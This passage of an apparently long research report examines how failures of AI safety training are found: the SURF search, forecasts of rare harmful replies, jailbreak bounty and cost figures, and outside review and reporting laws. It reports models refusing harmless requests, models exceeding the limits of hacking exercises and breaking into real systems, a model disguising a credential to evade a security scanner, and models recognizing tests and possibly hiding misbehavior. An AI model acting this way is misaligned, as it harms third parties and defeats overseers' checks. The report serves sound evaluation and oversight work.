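A third tool, SURF, searches for the features of a request that set off a known kind of bad reply. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Chunky Post-Training*, named for the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behavior. A chunk can also teach something by accident. If most of the formally worded requests in the data ask for computer code, for example, a model may learn to answer formal language with code.

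SURF starts with a written description of the failure and a long list of attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose up to five attributes and have a language model write a request that has all of them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the requests to the model under test, and have a judge score each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. Keep the highest-scoring requests found so far.
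4. Give each attribute a weight, and choose attributes for the next round in proportion to their weights.

The weight of an attribute *a* is

> *w*(*a*) = sum of the scores of all saved requests that have *a*

Suppose SURF has saved three requests, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the third mentions science, the yes-or-no attribute has a weight of 170 and the science attribute has a weight of 40. The next round will choose the yes-or-no attribute about four times as often. The search therefore concentrates on whatever has worked, and people can see what it has found because the attributes are in plain language. Each search may settle on a different weakness, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel for up to 20 rounds. At those settings, testing one model for one kind of failure could take 108,000 requests.

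The table shows how many of the 75 requests that came out of each set of searches produced a clear failure:

| Model | Ignores distress or other needs of the user | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 88% | 12% | 13% |
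| Grok 4.1 mini | 60% | 13% | 100% |

SURF selected these requests because they caused failures, so the rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. But the failures were repeatable. When Murray and colleagues reworded the most effective requests and sent each version 100 times, the models generally still failed in tens of percent of cases.

The most serious failures are in the first column. For instance, Opus 4.5 answered a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as if the message were a riddle, and several models focused on a task and missed signs of suicidal thoughts. A standard test of self-harm requests could easily miss the second failure, because the user asks for help with something else.

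Small changes in wording could completely hide a failure from testers. When Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7, it wrongly answered "no" in all 20 attempts, but it never did so when they asked whether it was true that 2+5=7.

Murray and colleagues traced some failures of Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to their source. One set of about 11,000 examples taught the model to push back against users, and about 250 of these corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In experiments, adding examples with true claims or removing those with false claims reduced the problem. A developer who can find the cause in the data can therefore correct the model's responses to more than the one request that exposed the failure.

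There is still little evidence of how well SURF finds failures of safety training. Murray and colleagues looked for needless refusals but not for harmful requests that models failed to refuse. They used only single messages, and the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products greatly reduced the failures. They intend SURF to catch failures before release, and it is reasonable to hope that it would have caught these, but they have not shown this because the models they tested were already in public use.

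### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A search helps when a particular feature triggers the failure. Other failures are just rare, and a test of 1,000 requests may not produce any of them, even though they will occur once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this risk from near misses.

A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 looks safe to someone who sends the request once. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability, *p*, that each request in a test gets a harmful reply. They either send the request many times or read the probability of a particular harmful reply directly from the model. They then study how the largest values of *p* grow as the number of requests increases.

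The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It first converts each *p* to a score:

> score = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, the theory predicts that for large *n*

> ln(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

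This is a straight line. Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger *n*.

The calculation is easier to follow with *p* written as a power of ten. On this line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that a test of 1,000 requests finds that one request in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from 4 to 3, so the factor is 3/4:

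| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the most dangerous request gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no harmful replies. The developer could then use the rule of three to conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of such requests get a harmful reply. According to the forecast, a million requests will probably also include one that gets a harmful reply about once in 18 tries, which matters a great deal if someone can find that request and repeat it.

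Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all of their settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

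Some forecasts could be far off, though. The average error across settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large made little practical difference. A smaller, more realistic test counted a request as working if the reply contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

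The method assumes that future requests will be of the same kind as the test requests. If users start to write in another language or connect the model to new tools, the line no longer applies. The method also doesn't account for people who adapt their requests to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas popular models receive billions a day. Measuring *p* for an agent would also be expensive, because the tester has to repeat the whole task many times.

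Forecasting is therefore most useful for a rare failure in a condition that developers already test.

### Models that recognize a test

Many capable models can detect when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave more cautiously than in ordinary use. This makes good test results harder to trust, though a failure in a test is still evidence of a problem.

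Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any it rated implausible to be rewritten, and researchers added realistic detail to the scenarios. Together, these changes lowered the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone lowered it by 37.2%, and the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%. Anthropic expects that unstated recognition of tests also fell, but has no firm evidence of how much.

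Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes to the tests as before. This could mean that recognizing the tests had not led models to hide much misbehavior, or that they still recognized the tests but had stopped mentioning it. Some models took drastic action on their own initiative less often, but only because the opportunities to misbehave were now so well buried in ordinary material that the models sometimes overlooked them.

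In separate work, Anthropic gave the auditor real products' instructions, tool definitions and code. A model comparing a Petri transcript with one from real use then mistook the Petri transcript for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The tests were still fairly easy to spot, since guessing at random would give 50%. The rate of reward hacking in the tests did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about that behavior.

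Other testers have taken the same approach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool on top of Petri to imitate real working conditions, and used it to test whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. According to Anthropic, an add-on to Petri's third version runs tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in actual use. That version came out in May 2026, when Anthropic passed the project to a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

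A model can also mistake a real task for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did, and more realistic tests do not solve this problem. Developers can check for it before release by varying the signs that a task is real, as Anthropic did in its reruns after the incidents.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Each of these practices depends on what its designer thought of. A pairwise plan covers only the dimensions its designer listed. SURF needs a description of the failure, and it took its attributes from the training data of one model. Petri needs someone to suggest a scenario. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but the audits before July 2026 included no scenario like the security exercises that went wrong.

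Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Anthropic's audits found that models failed at different rates, but it cautioned that the differences might arise partly because it had not found the version of the scenario most likely to make each model fail.

Adaptive testing by people suffers least from this problem, because testers can invent approaches during the test. For automated tools, Anthropic recommends collecting ideas from real incidents, other researchers' work and situations that may arise only with future models. It also invites outsiders to contribute scenarios. Petri 2.0 added 70 new scenarios, including some in which several agents collude.

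Developers could also measure how complete their lists are by recording whether each failure found after release involved a condition on the list. If 15 of 20 failures did, the developer should have caught those 15 with more or better tests. The other five would show which dimensions to add. If the share of failures involving unlisted conditions stayed near a quarter from one model to the next, the list would not be keeping up with how people use the models.

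## Do outside testers, bounties and reporting rules shorten the delay?

Outside testers shorten the delay when they have access to the condition in which a failure occurs. Bounties can get months of searching done in a few days, but only for the target the prize covers. Reporting rules have little effect on discovery, because their deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, and they mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm.

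### Who finds the failures

Nobody seems to have counted which groups find failures of safety training most often. In the cases with known dates, outsiders published the first measurements of failures in other languages, after fine-tuning and in agents. Developers published the first for long conversations, where they had the advantage of seeing how people used their products. Academics have a reason to publish what they find and users usually don't, so these cases overstate the share of failures found by academics and understate the share found by users.

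Individual users and hobbyists do find failures. Bing's first users did, and so did Shane Jones, the software engineer whom OpenAI thanked for the Morse code finding. Rival laboratories sometimes find them too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, but such exchanges appear to be rare.

Governments now find these failures too. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these actions affected real people and organizations. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester would need only 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

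At the time, AISI connected its hacking tests to the internet as standard, but has since stopped. The change protects outsiders but also removes the condition that exposed the failure. To keep testing for it, AISI would need a convincing imitation of the internet.

### What a bounty measures

A bounty pays people to find faults. The best-documented one for language models tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

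Anthropic's paper on the classifiers reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months in a private first round and found no universal jailbreak. That version of the classifiers also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The classifiers held for about five days. Four people eventually got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

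One person working 40 hours a week would need 21 months to put in 3,700 hours. In the waiting-time model, a bounty raises both *r*, the number of tests, and *q*, the chance that someone who finds a failure reports it, but only for the target it covers. A challenge about chemical weapons provides little evidence about whether a chatbot's safeguards hold up over a month of conversations with a distressed teenager.

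In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its own experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

More recently, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, a looser standard than Anthropic's.

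| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

### What a longer search does and does not show

A longer search deters people with little skill or patience, and someone who has to send thousands of suspicious requests gives the developer more chances to notice and close the account. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is also too wide to be measurement error, since FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models.

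The exact figures are much less reliable. Anthropic's public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time runs from about 660 to 146,000 hours. The private round produced none in 3,000 hours, which shows only that the average was probably above 1,000 hours for those participants and that version.

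An hour of an AISI expert's work is not equivalent to an hour of a volunteer's, because skill matters as well as time. FAR.AI based its main figures on a low-effort attacker, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also held back some attacks, and describes its ranking as a floor that does not certify any model as secure.

Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to search for it, because anyone who sees it online can copy it in minutes. A long search therefore protects users only if the developer learns of the jailbreak and responds before it spreads.

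### Obstacles to testing and reporting

Testing a model's safeguards usually means sending it requests that its terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that these terms discourage honest research, because a tester risks losing an account or facing legal action. Some developers run access programs for researchers, but the developer chooses who takes part, which can exclude its critics.

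Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing faults. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend the accounts of people doing such research. Because criminals could pose as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet applicants. The company would then not have to trust everyone or pick its own examiners.

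It is hard to tell how much difference a safe harbor would make, since there is no record of the tests people were afraid to run. The failures in other languages and after fine-tuning were discovered without one. A safe harbor would probably help most with agents and severe misuse, where a realistic test looks most like an attack.

A researcher who finds a failure may have nowhere suitable to report it. Software companies have had shared systems for handling such reports for decades, but many AI developers' bug bounties covered conventional security flaws and excluded unsafe answers. NewsGuard asked OpenAI about its test in Chinese and got no reply. A failure may also affect several companies' models, and telling one company does not warn the others.

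*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a center that would pass each report to every affected developer. If the center also logged repeat reports, researchers could see how often separate teams find the same failure. Capture-recapture methods need that figure to estimate how many failures remain unfound, but journals seldom publish it.

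### Public failures that nobody repairs

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, shows how little a public report can achieve. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed all 50 of their jailbreak tests (Fortune, 2025).

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested a much later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests in every field they tested. This took them about 15 minutes. Two other approaches succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model remained nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding,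 so this was a true generalization failure.

In this case the jailbreak was public before the new model came out, so there was no discovery lag to shorten. DeepSeek could have tried it before release, but may never have seen it, because it was posted on social media rather than reported to the company. A shared reporting system would at least make sure that developers are told about such jailbreaks.

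Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can recall or repair weights that people have already downloaded. That does not fully excuse DeepSeek, because the researchers ran all their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could add a filter at any time. FAR.AI's later comparison of four models suggests that ignorance is not the main problem elsewhere either, since every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers were already defending against.

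### What outside reviewers can see

Outsiders cannot test a company's internal monitoring or read its logs without permission. In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues tried to judge such matters from Anthropic's risk report. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

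Anthropic cut nothing from the review, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions. The review came about two months after the report and three months after the date the report describes.

A reviewer who has only a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but not facts that the company left out or did not know. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, and found in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In a March review of a separate report on sabotage, METR (2026) warned that models might notice Anthropic's alignment tests and so weaken them. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the sabotage report within three weeks of the original, so review can quickly improve a document.

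But the February report also left out a gap that Anthropic had not yet found. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors who rated or tested its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used a model to search all the conversations. Its staff read the 62 flagged conversations that could not be explained by red-teaming or another innocent purpose, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

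An outsider's tip did expose a different flaw on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the delay came before the tip.

### Closer access, with conditions

AI companies have begun to give outside reviewers internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessing the risks from agents that they use internally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organization's system that January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in happened during a hacking test and may have been outside the trial's scope. Still, it shows that reviewers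 can work with a company for a month without anyone noticing a serious failure recorded in its logs.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

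There is some evidence that outside review helps. Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it also found it plausible, almost four months later, that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

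METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR was free to state its overall conclusions on risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

This would matter less if there were an agreed way to measure the risk. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because everyone knows the accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no such methods and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop those methods. Anthropic replies that some of the information could help malicious people or competitors. That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical secrets,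 but a weaker one for withholding the rate and date of a failure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside review also depends on what employees feel free to tell the reviewers. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

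The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

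The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff share, even with a reviewer it has invited. But the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If so, that could delay the discovery of failures whether or not OpenAI's decision was justified. Employees who are unsure what they may share with evaluators will probably tell them less, so clear written rules would help both sides.

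California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

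| Rule | Deadline for a first report | When the deadline starts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

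None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report that GPT-4 answered half of a set of harmful requests written in Zulu. California's law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, comes closest among the known cases, though it is doubtful that the incident showed enough added risk to qualify. New York's amended law largely follows California's definition.

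New York's legislature had first passed a broader version. It would have covered a critical failure of a developer's technical controls, even if it caused no harm, as long as the failure was evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. Some generalization failures could have met that test, such as a model's safeguards against biological weapons failing in one language.

The European code also ties incident reports to harm, although its category for cybersecurity breaches could arguably cover a model that breaks into a real company's systems during a test. A separate provision is more relevant to failures that have hurt nobody. It requires developers who sign the code to update their safety report on a model, and send the update to the EU's AI Office, if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A serious generalization failure could trigger this requirement,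 but the developer decides whether it does.

Shorter reporting deadlines would not have reduced the delay much in the cases with known dates. Anthropic published its first three hacking incidents six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. A 72-hour limit would have saved three days. A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage developers from searching their logs, since they only have to report what they find.

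Lawmakers could instead require developers to publish which languages, conversation lengths and tools they tested before release, with the failure rate for each. Outsiders would then know which ones the developers had not tested.
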